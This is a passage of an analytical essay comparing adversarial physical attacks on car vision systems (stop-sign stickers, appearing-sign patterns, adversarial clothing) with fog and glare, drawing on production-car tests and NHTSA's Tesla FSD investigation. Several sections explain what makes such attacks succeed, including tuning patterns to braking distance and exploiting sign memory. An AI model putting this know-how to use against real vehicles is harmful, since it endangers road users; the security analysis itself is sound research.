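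Weather could plausibly cause both mistakes. Snow and sensor noise add sharp, irregular detail across the image, which LGS or Jedi might treat as part of a patch. Fog reduces detail, so a patch could fall below the level that triggers removal. If a defence removed areas whose brightness changes score above 0.5, a patch that scores 1.0 in clear air would score 0.37 in fog that cuts its contrast to 37%, and the defence would miss it. The patch would also be fainter, but so would the object it is meant to hide. Blur might help the defence by damaging the patch, as it did on the toy cars in the ARMOR test.

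Li and colleagues tested the removal methods only on undegraded images. *The Unseen Adversaries* tests a defence on noisy images, but that defence only detects whether an image contains a patch. It doesn't locate or remove the patch, or make the object detector more robust. It uses a standard vision network to extract features from the image and a simple classifier to label them as patched or unpatched. The paper trains the classifier on patched and unpatched images without noise, then tests it on images with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise.

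When the test patch had appeared in training, noise lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 95.9% on COCO and from 97.9% to 94.9% on ImageNet. With new patches, noise lowered the accuracy of the best version of the defence from about 80% to 74% on COCO and from 77% to 71% on ImageNet. An unfamiliar patch reduced accuracy much more than noise did. The test did not include fog, rain, snow or blur.

The study doesn't report false alarms separately, and accuracy alone doesn't show how often noise causes them. The COCO test with familiar patches had equal numbers of patched and unpatched images, so an accuracy of 95.9% could mean that the defence wrongly flagged anywhere from none to about 8% of the unpatched images. On roads, where almost no frame contains a patch, a rate of 8% would produce more than two false alarms every second at 30 frames per second.

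The study also reports that accuracy went from 85.26% to 79.81% when random noise was added during training. The lower figure may reflect noise in the test images rather than any harm from the training, because the defence also scored about 80% in noisy tests without noise training.

The table below combines these detector results with earlier results on stylised images and synthetic fog. "Not checked" means that none of the studies named here measured that combination, though others may have.

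| Training or defence | Patches | Average over synthetic corruptions | Fog and snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small whole-image perturbations | Better on two detectors, worse on one | Better | Better with Det-AdvProp; worse with adversarial contrastive training |
| Patches and small perturbations (PBCAT) | Better on three detectors | Not checked | Not checked |
| Stylised and ordinary images | Not checked | Better | Better in synthetic fog, slightly better in real snow |
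| Synthetic fog | Not checked | Not checked | Better in a small test in real fog |
| Patch removal, without retraining | Better with three methods, worse with one | Not checked | Not checked |

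## What physical attacks do to commercial vehicles

A typical car camera takes about 20 pictures a second, so a detector that misses a stop sign in one frame may still detect it in the next, 50 milliseconds later. The car's software combines the detector's results over time and may also use maps and other sensors. An attack can therefore succeed in most frames without changing what the car does.

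### From missed frames to a missed stop

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames. It usually starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists these thresholds as four detections and six misses for Baidu Apollo, a full driving system, and four detections and 40 misses for a tracker from a research paper. If an attack hides a sign in 70% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.7⁶, or 12%. For 40 frames, the chance is less than one in a million.

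A hiding attack on a stop sign has to ensure that the car has no track of the sign when it reaches its braking distance, because a later detection leaves too little room to stop. Even then, the car's map may already contain the sign. Radar or lidar can register a pedestrian the camera missed, although neither can read a printed speed limit. The planner may also slow the car for another reason, such as a queue at the junction.

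Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying three earlier attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and detector. The researchers then simulated a car with a tracker and Apollo's planner, and dropped its stop-sign detections at the rates measured on the road. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never passed the stop line.

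The control shows that the 71% figure for the stickers on YOLO v2 comes mostly from distances at which the detector can't find any stop sign.

| Distance | Plain sign detected | Stickered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0–0.1% |

The average covers nine distance ranges, and in five of them YOLO v2 never found the plain sign. Between 10 and 20 metres it found the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers helped the attacker only within 10 metres, which is about the distance a car needs to stop when braking hard from 25 mph.

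Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the stretch of road between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector finds a plain sign. Earlier attacks had sampled all sign sizes equally in training, but the new ones sampled each size as often as a car would see it when approaching at constant speed. The car spends half of a 40-metre approach between 40 and 20 metres from the sign, where it looks small, and only a quarter between 20 and 10. The share of frames showing a sign s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s². With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in 43 of 60 runs, counting only speeds at which it always stopped for a plain sign.

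Even the earlier attacks could work if the car braked gently. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s². Between 35 and 40 metres away, YOLO v5 detected the plain sign in 25% of frames and the attacked sign in none. With gentle braking, one of these attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of tests with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system.

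Pedestrians were easier to hide. An earlier T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. Wang and colleagues give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions might have happened without the pattern.

The simulation may understate an attack's effect on a tracker because it dropped detections at random, frame by frame, while real misses tend to cluster. In the road test by Cao and colleagues, the detector missed the patched person for 69 frames in a row, which would be longer than either of the tracker settings above allows.

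### A production car in 2019

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported what they believed was the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. They altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different limit. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the patterns on their own classifiers and relied on the patterns also working against the car's system.

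To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from different angles. They kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the plain sign correctly. They chose a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove a car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

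About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The signs had already been heavily selected, so this rate is a poor estimate for a typical pattern. But an attacker needs only one sign that works and could select signs in the same way.

The 40% also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored the attacks. They counted an attack as a failure if the car showed no speed limit, which would be a success in a study of hiding attacks. They counted it as a success if the sign-recognition system froze for about a minute, which happened unexpectedly with some signs.

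### Four cars on a car park roof

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on production vehicles. It was presented at a security conference in February 2025, and its lead researcher also led the 2023 simulations. The team tested four of these five vehicles: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

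The researchers reproduced three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They designed one version of each attack on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of pattern and function. They tested each combination three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure. An attack counted as a success if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

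| Car and function | Patterns tested | Patterns that worked | Sign kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One was Eykholt and colleagues' attack designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues designed on YOLO v5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

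The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign.

An attacker who puts one of these patterns on a public sign, without knowing which cars will pass, would probably achieve little. But an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from C2 in particular could rent a C2 and would find a working pattern within six tries.

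When UC Irvine (2025) announced the study, it said the researchers had shown that sign-recognition systems can be tricked into seeing signs that don't exist or missing ones that do, leading to potentially dangerous driving. The tests on the cars covered only hiding attacks and measured what the dashboard displayed rather than how the car drove.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign. The speed-limit systems showed a new limit only once the car was alongside the sign. To test whether the cars stored signs, they parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had stood.

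In every test, C2, C3 and C4 responded as though the sign were still there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary tracking usually holds an object for less than three seconds. These systems seem to store the sign's type and position until the car passes that position, a behavior Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. C1 showed no such memory.

If the system stores a sign once it detects it, a single detection can determine the outcome of the whole approach. An appearing attack therefore has to succeed at only one moment, whereas a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the system could store the sign.

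Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly, but memory alone can't explain the results. C1 had no memory and still resisted all six attacks, while both successful attacks were on a function with memory. The attack patterns may have transferred poorly to most of the cars' detectors.

### Twenty chances to detect a sign

Suppose a car has m moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and that success at each moment is independent of the others. If a hiding attack succeeds with probability p at each moment, and an appearing attack with probability q, then:

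$$
P(\text{sign stays hidden})=p^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign appears})=1-(1-q)^m
$$

If a detector runs at 20 independent moments during an approach, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment keeps the sign hidden throughout in about 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰). An appearing attack that succeeds 10% of the time at each moment produces a false sign at least once in about 88% of approaches.

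Neighbouring frames aren't independent, however. This table keeps the same success rates but changes how the moments are related.

| Relation between the 20 moments | Sign stays hidden (p = 90%) | False sign appears (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups of five | 66% | 34% |
| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 10% |

Correlation therefore helps hiding attacks and hurts appearing attacks. Differences in success rate between distances can have the opposite effect. If a hiding attack always works at 18 of the 20 moments but never at the two nearest the sign, its average success rate is 90%, yet it never hides the sign for a whole approach.

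A slower car gives the system more chances to detect a sign. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the system needs a one-second view to store a sign, it gets about 22 chances at 5 mph on the car park roof and three or four at 30 mph on an ordinary road. With four chances, the same hiding attack would succeed in 66% of approaches instead of about 10%. Wang and colleagues chose the slow speed for safety, but it may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

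Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a measure that researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the detection distance d into n ranges and measure the share of frames f in which the attack hides the sign in each range. With speed v and storage time t, the system has d/(vt) chances to store the sign, and the estimated success rate is:

$$
\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}
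$$

They averaged this over three speeds and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded against YOLO v2 in 57% of frames, but in only an estimated 7% of approaches. For the 2019 hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3, the corresponding rates were 87% and 45%. A similar formula for appearing attacks gave 88% for their false stop sign, almost twice the rate for their hiding attack.

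These estimates depend heavily on the storage time, and the car tests show only that it is at most one second. At 30 mph, the formula gives the stickers a success rate of about 15% if storage takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second. The formula also treats the ranges as independent, so it probably underestimates hiding attacks whose successes come in long runs.

### False signs on two production cars

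If memory makes appearing attacks easier, they should work better on commercial systems than hiding attacks do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested appearing attacks on two unnamed production vehicles. They used a text-to-image model to create patterns that look like logos or street art but that detectors mistake for traffic signs.

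On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed the patterns ahead of the car or to one side and drove past them ten times in each arrangement. Between runs, they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the memory account predicts. But the attack, the cars and the signs were all different, and Ma and colleagues couldn't observe individual frames inside the cars, so the result doesn't show that memory made the difference. They also don't report testing the cars with an ordinary picture of similar shape and colour as a control. In their survey, 21% of people thought one of the patterns contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Some of the patterns may therefore look enough like a sign that mistaking them for one is understandable.

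A single detection may be enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but a car must detect the sign early to brake for it. In simulation, Ma and colleagues' false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs, while three patterns from earlier attacks never did. They attribute the difference to the distance at which the patterns work. In outdoor tests with YOLO v3, their pattern worked from as far as 30 metres, while one of the earlier patterns worked only from about 15 metres, which left the simulated car too little time to react.

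Few studies measure how an attack changes driving, and most of those use simulators. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) scores attacks on three driving agents by how much of the route the agents complete and how often they leave their lane. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) feeds false values into the system instead of using a real patch, so it tests the car's safety functions but assumes that a patch would work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign simulations as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, with the vehicle responding to its camera feed.

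### How far the car tests generalise

Wang and colleagues estimate that the four cars they tested represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every vehicle sold by all five brands on their list, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brands may use different cameras or software, so the true share could be much lower.

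The success rates are also uncertain because each combination was run only three times. Using 95% confidence intervals, a combination that succeeded in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as 29%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate as high as 71%. The 28 failed combinations are stronger evidence together, because they add up to 84 runs without a success. Some of those patterns could still work occasionally, but it is unlikely that many of them work half the time.

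All of the attacks on production cars were black-box, so the tests don't show how well a pattern would work if an attacker extracted the detector from a car and optimised the pattern against it directly. The cars are unnamed, so other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same systems or check whether a software update has changed the result. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers what they had found, so C2's weakness may no longer exist.

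The tests on C1 to C4 and on Ma and colleagues' two cars took place in sunshine, and Morgulis and colleagues drove only by day. None of these studies tested an attack on a production car in fog, rain, snow or darkness.

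## The argument that natural degradation is the more common threat

Fog and glare reach ordinary drivers without anyone arranging them, while researchers carried out all of the production-car attacks described so far. This contrast supports an argument that engineers should worry about natural degradation before physical attacks. It has four premises:

1. Natural degradation is frequent.
2. It makes detectors fail in ways that matter for safety.
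3. Malicious physical attacks are rare, and they don't work reliably on deployed systems.
4. Research effort should go where the expected harm is greatest.

Tocchetti and colleagues come closest to making this argument outright. They call natural perturbations "a common real-world menace that needs further attention" and say they are more likely to occur than adversarial ones. Their source for this is an earlier survey by Drenkow and colleagues, not a count of incidents.

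*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) supports only part of this argument. Borji writes that errors from visible changes to an image matter as much as errors from invisible ones, and "perhaps are more prevalent". Visible changes include blur and poor lighting, but also a sticker on a stop sign, so this comparison groups printed attacks with fog and does not show which is more common.

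In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complain that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They object to the focus on an attacker who may change every pixel slightly but do nothing else. They want researchers to favour real threats while still considering hypothetical future ones. This partly supports the fourth premise, but criticising unrealistic attacks is different from arguing that weather is the bigger threat.

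### How often visibility is poor

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supports the first premise. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", but gives no figure. Glare makes the claim more plausible than fog alone would, because a low sun can shine into a camera on any clear morning.

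Counting foggy hours would still exaggerate the danger, since most detectors can cope with thin fog. When visibility is 600 metres, a sign 50 metres away keeps about 78% of its contrast. The first premise therefore depends on how often fog is thick enough to hide objects, which will vary greatly between a desert and a coast.

A manufacturer could also program its cars not to drive themselves in fog. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. If that domain excludes dense fog, a detector that fails in dense fog should cause few crashes.

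This objection works only if the manufacturer has limited the system to a domain and the car can detect when it has left it. The letter concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers and brakes using cameras alone while the driver supervises. NHTSA quotes a company post saying that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". It also quotes Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight.

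### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Benchmarks support the second premise. One standard detector lost almost half its score in dense synthetic fog. NHTSA's investigation of FSD adds evidence from real roads. The agency opened it on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes, and raised it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical stage that can lead to a recall. The estimated number of vehicles under investigation rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, partly because the later figure includes newer model years.

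NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, lists nine crashes. A second NHTSA document, which opened the engineering analysis the same day, adds six recent incidents that may be related.

The investigation is mainly about the warning to the driver. NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. A car can fail in three ways here, each with a different remedy.

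| Failure | What NHTSA reports | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The car misses an object | In additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | Better detection, or another kind of sensor |
| The car doesn't notice that its view is poor | In crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras | A better check on image quality |
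| The driver gets no useful warning | In crashes it reviewed, any alert came only immediately before impact | Earlier and clearer alerts |

Only the first row is a detector failure of the kind that benchmarks measure. A car that fails to detect a stopped lorry in fog may still avoid hitting it if the driver gets a warning in time and brakes. Several protections therefore failed together in each of the nine crashes, and drivers may have dealt with many more undetected objects themselves.

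Warnings have the same threshold problem as detections. Drivers may learn to ignore alerts that appear in every light haze, but an alert comes too late if the car waits until it is certain. NHTSA asks Tesla for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses, and for the trade-offs Tesla saw when trying to reduce false alarms. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

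NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and NHTSA considers the document relevant to what the company understood about the limits of a camera-only system. If radar would have found the vehicles that FSD missed, the choice of sensors is as much at fault as the detector.

Tesla has changed the system at least once since the crashes began. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla told NHTSA that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

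### One death and probably one injury

Press accounts differ from NHTSA's table on how many people were hurt. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, following Reuters, reports one deadly crash and two others that caused injuries. NHTSA's table lists one fatal incident, one death, and two "injury incidents" but only one injury.

Two separate injury crashes would mean at least two injured people, so the press version doesn't fit the table. NHTSA most likely counted the fatal crash as one of the two injury incidents. The CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* supports this, as it describes the original four crashes as including one that killed a pedestrian and one with an alleged injury. The nine crashes probably left one person dead and one reported injured.

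The investigation was still open in late 2026. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July, with answers due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and on individual crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, describes the investigation in the present tense.

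Tesla began releasing a new version of FSD on 21 November. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla says in the release notes that the new version handles speed better in bad weather. That would help if the car slows down in fog, but slowing down is different from detecting that the cameras are obscured or warning the driver.

### A count without a rate

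Nine crashes divided by 3.2 million vehicles is a poor measure of the risk in low visibility, because some of those cars rarely use FSD and most of their driving is in good visibility. A useful rate would divide crashes in fog or glare by the miles that cars drove with FSD in those conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't supply that rate.

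Tesla publishes an average crash rate for all conditions. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD travelled about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes serious enough to deploy an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million miles for Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. These averages can't settle the question about visibility.

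| Conditions | Miles with FSD | Serious crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100,000,000 | 15 | 6.7 million |
| Fog or glare | 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.33 million |
| All | 101,000,000 | 18 | 5.6 million |

The overall rate falls within Tesla's reported range, but the crash rate in fog or glare is 20 times the rate in clear conditions. Even that wouldn't show that FSD is worse than a person, because people also crash more often in fog. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same roads in the same fog.

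The count of nine could be too high or too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

However, poor visibility at the scene of a crash doesn't prove that it caused the crash. Digital Trends describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of freeway in California just before midnight on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, or that darkness or the emergency lights affected the cameras, so someone tallying crashes by cause could plausibly classify this one in several ways.

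Many errors also happen in clear images. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a report that FSD mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an error that requires neither an attacker nor bad weather. NHTSA is separately investigating cars using FSD for traffic-law violations, which seem to happen most often at intersections. Natural degradation could therefore be more common than attacks and still account for only a small share of failures.

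### What an empty record of attacks would mean

The third premise is that attacks are both unreliable and rare. There is direct evidence that they are unreliable on deployed systems, where hiding attacks succeeded in only 6.67% of tests on four production cars, but it is much harder to establish that they are rare.

Demonstrations show that attacks on cars are possible, but they can't establish how often criminals carry them out. Tocchetti and colleagues say that stickers on the ground fooled Tesla's Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, but their source is a security study by Tencent's Keen Lab. Finding out whether anyone has done this maliciously would require searching records of crashes, vandalism and odd vehicle behaviour.

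Suppose such a search covered N crash reports and found no attacks. Let q be the true share of crashes that involve an attack, and s the chance that a report of such a crash would reveal it. The search would find nothing with probability of about e^(−Nqs). That probability falls to 5% when Nqs is about 3, which gives an upper limit on q with 95% confidence:

$$
q_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{N\,s}
$$

If 1,000 crash reports record no adversarial attacks and investigators recognise every attack, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of crashes involving an attack is about 0.3%. The limit rises to about 3% if investigators recognise only one attack in ten. If they never recognise attacks, the reports set no upper limit on that share.

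There are good reasons to think s is small. A stickered sign can look like vandalism, and someone may clean it before an investigator arrives. The car's data may show only that it didn't detect a sign, the same record an ordinary miss would leave.

Public crash reports may also omit useful details. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla withheld the account of the crash, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Manufacturers have to file these reports when driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of a crash, so an attack that made a car run a stop sign without hitting anything wouldn't appear in them.

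If investigators examined thousands of crashes thoroughly and found no adversarial attacks, attacks could hardly be a leading cause of crashes today. That finding would not show that attacks are hard to carry out or that nobody will attempt them in the future.

### Who would bother

Motive may explain the frequency of attacks better than technical difficulty does. Gilmer and colleagues describe a real case of people evading a machine-learning system, in which pirates streaming pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen so that automatic copyright checks won't recognise the broadcast. The pirates gain viewers, who don't mind the poor picture, whereas altering a stop sign offers no comparable profit.

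Gilmer and colleagues also suggest asking whether an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can take it down or put a bag over it, which works on every detector and on human drivers and requires no computing. A printed pattern is mainly useful to someone who wants the sign to look normal to people, so that nobody reports it, or who wants to affect only one make of car.

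Pedestrians also have little motive to wear adversarial clothing that hides them from a car's detector, since the car might then hit them. The motive is much stronger in front of a security camera, where the wearer benefits from going unseen. Indoor cameras are not exposed to fog either, so attacks could be a more common threat than weather in a shop, even if the reverse is true on a road. A general claim that natural degradation is the more common threat to "perception" does not account for this difference.

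### Why attackers are different from fog

A security engineer can accept that attacks are rare today and still reject the argument, because an attacker can choose a place where a missed stop is more dangerous than average, such as a junction with fast cross traffic and a blind corner. Suppose one missed stop in 1,000 leads to a crash on average, but one in 20 does at that junction. Then 1,000 missed stops would cause one crash at ordinary junctions and 50 at the one the attacker chose.

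Borji argues that adversarial changes don't have to be invisible. An attacker can put the pattern up when no one is watching, and people can't check every input to a system that runs at large scale.

One altered object can affect every passing car that uses the same vulnerable model. The attacker has to develop the attack only once, perhaps on a rented car, and can print more copies for very little. Shared software also helps the defender, since one update could protect the whole fleet. But the manufacturer has to discover the attack first, and a few missed stops at one junction may not stand out.

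The attack is no less dangerous to the car's occupants in clear weather. The car is inside its operational design domain, may be going faster than it would in fog, and has nothing to trigger a request for the driver to take over. A system that detects glare or fog would issue no warning because the image is sharp and well lit. Even a perfect fix for the defect that NHTSA alleges against Tesla would therefore not prevent this failure.

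Past data is also more useful for handling weather than for handling attacks. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, its results form a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Weather doesn't depend on the model either, so last winter's images of fog remain useful next winter. But an attacker who moves second can study the new detector and design a pattern to fool it.

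More people may also want to attack detectors as cars rely on them more. A stop-sign attack achieves little if only a few cars on the road read signs and a driver supervises each one, but it becomes more attractive if thousands of driverless cars use the same model. The absence of attacks so far is therefore weak evidence of how common they would be in that situation.

This is a strong reply to the claim that rare attacks can be ignored. But it doesn't show that attacks will become common, and it assumes an adversarial pattern that works on the target car. Anyone comparing the two threats has to weigh these possibilities against the harm that fog and glare already cause.

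### The same 1,000 misses

An invented example shows how closely the comparison depends on a few numbers. Suppose cars approach stop signs in fog 1,000,000 times in a year and dangerously miss 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 dangerous misses. Now suppose that someone alters one sign, that 2,000 cars with the vulnerable model pass it each day, and that 10% of them dangerously miss it:

$$
1{,}000{,}000\times 0.001=1{,}000,\qquad
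2{,}000\times 0.10\times 5\ \text{days}=1{,}000
$$

One altered sign causes as many dangerous misses in five days as fog does in a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Misses in fog | Misses at altered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone removes the sign after one day | 1,000 | 200 |
| The attacker can't test the car, and the pattern has a 1 in 15 chance of working | 1,000 | 67 on average |
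| The attacker alters 100 similar signs | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| One such attack every ten years | 1,000 | 100 a year on average |
| Drivers correct 50% of misses in fog and 95% on clear days | 500 uncorrected | 50 uncorrected |

The 1 in 15 is the 6.67% success rate from the production-car tests.

The fifth row matters most for the argument. With these numbers, fog causes more misses overall if fewer than one such attack happens per year, and attacks cause more if there are several. Crash records can't establish how often attacks happen, because attacks might go unrecognised in them.

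The last row shows why misses should also be weighted by their consequences. On a clear day, a supervising driver can see a sign that the car has missed, but in fog the driver may miss it too. Driverless cars don't have this backup, so moving to them from driver assistance would increase the harm from clear-day attacks more than the harm from fog.

An attack that causes a crash may also end sooner, because police can replace an altered sign but can't remove fog. Suppose one dangerous miss in 100 causes a crash. At 200 misses a day, the altered sign would cause its first crash after about half a day on average. If police then inspect and replace the sign, the attack ends after roughly 100 misses instead of 1,000. But someone has to connect the crash to the sign, and an attacker with many altered signs could cause several crashes before anyone does.

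Both miss rates in the example should count only the misses beyond those in a matched control. If cars dangerously miss 0.02% of ordinary stop signs on clear days, fog adds 0.08 percentage points, or 800 misses instead of 1,000. The same correction removes only 2 of the 1,000 misses at the altered sign. The uncorrected figures therefore slightly overstate the case that weather is the more common threat.

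### Common, harmful and worth studying

Natural degradation is very probably more common than physical attacks for cars today. Every car with a camera encounters glare, while a malicious attack requires someone with the skill and a reason to carry it out. The more common threat is not necessarily the more harmful one, because frequent failures can be mild.

In another Tesla investigation, for example, NHTSA looked at unexpected braking in a case covering 695,000 vehicles and closed it, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Drivers will notice and complain if a car sometimes brakes for no reason, but they may rarely crash.

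That result is mildly reassuring about appearing attacks, which can also cause needless braking. But an attacker could choose a place where stopping is dangerous, whereas accidental braking happens wherever the software errs. TechRadar reports two deaths in October 2025 after Teslas stopped on freeways and other vehicles hit them. These crashes show that stopping on a freeway can be deadly, but they don't show that false detections caused the stops. The cause is unknown, and the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep.

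The fourth premise, that research should follow expected harm, does not account for how much harm the research would prevent. Suppose fog causes 1,000 dangerous misses a year and attacks cause an expected 100. A year of extra work on fog might reduce its misses by 1%, because many groups have already worked on them, while a year of extra work on attacks might halve theirs. The work on fog would then prevent 10 misses a year, and the work on attacks would prevent 50. If there were an easy but neglected fix for fog, such as a clearer alert, the extra work would be better spent on fog.

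Cars that record their drives also collect images of fog and glare every day without any research effort, and a manufacturer can learn from these images if it labels them properly. The cars collect almost no images of optimised patches, so a manufacturer that sets its priorities only from recorded failures would have no attacks to train on until someone had used one.
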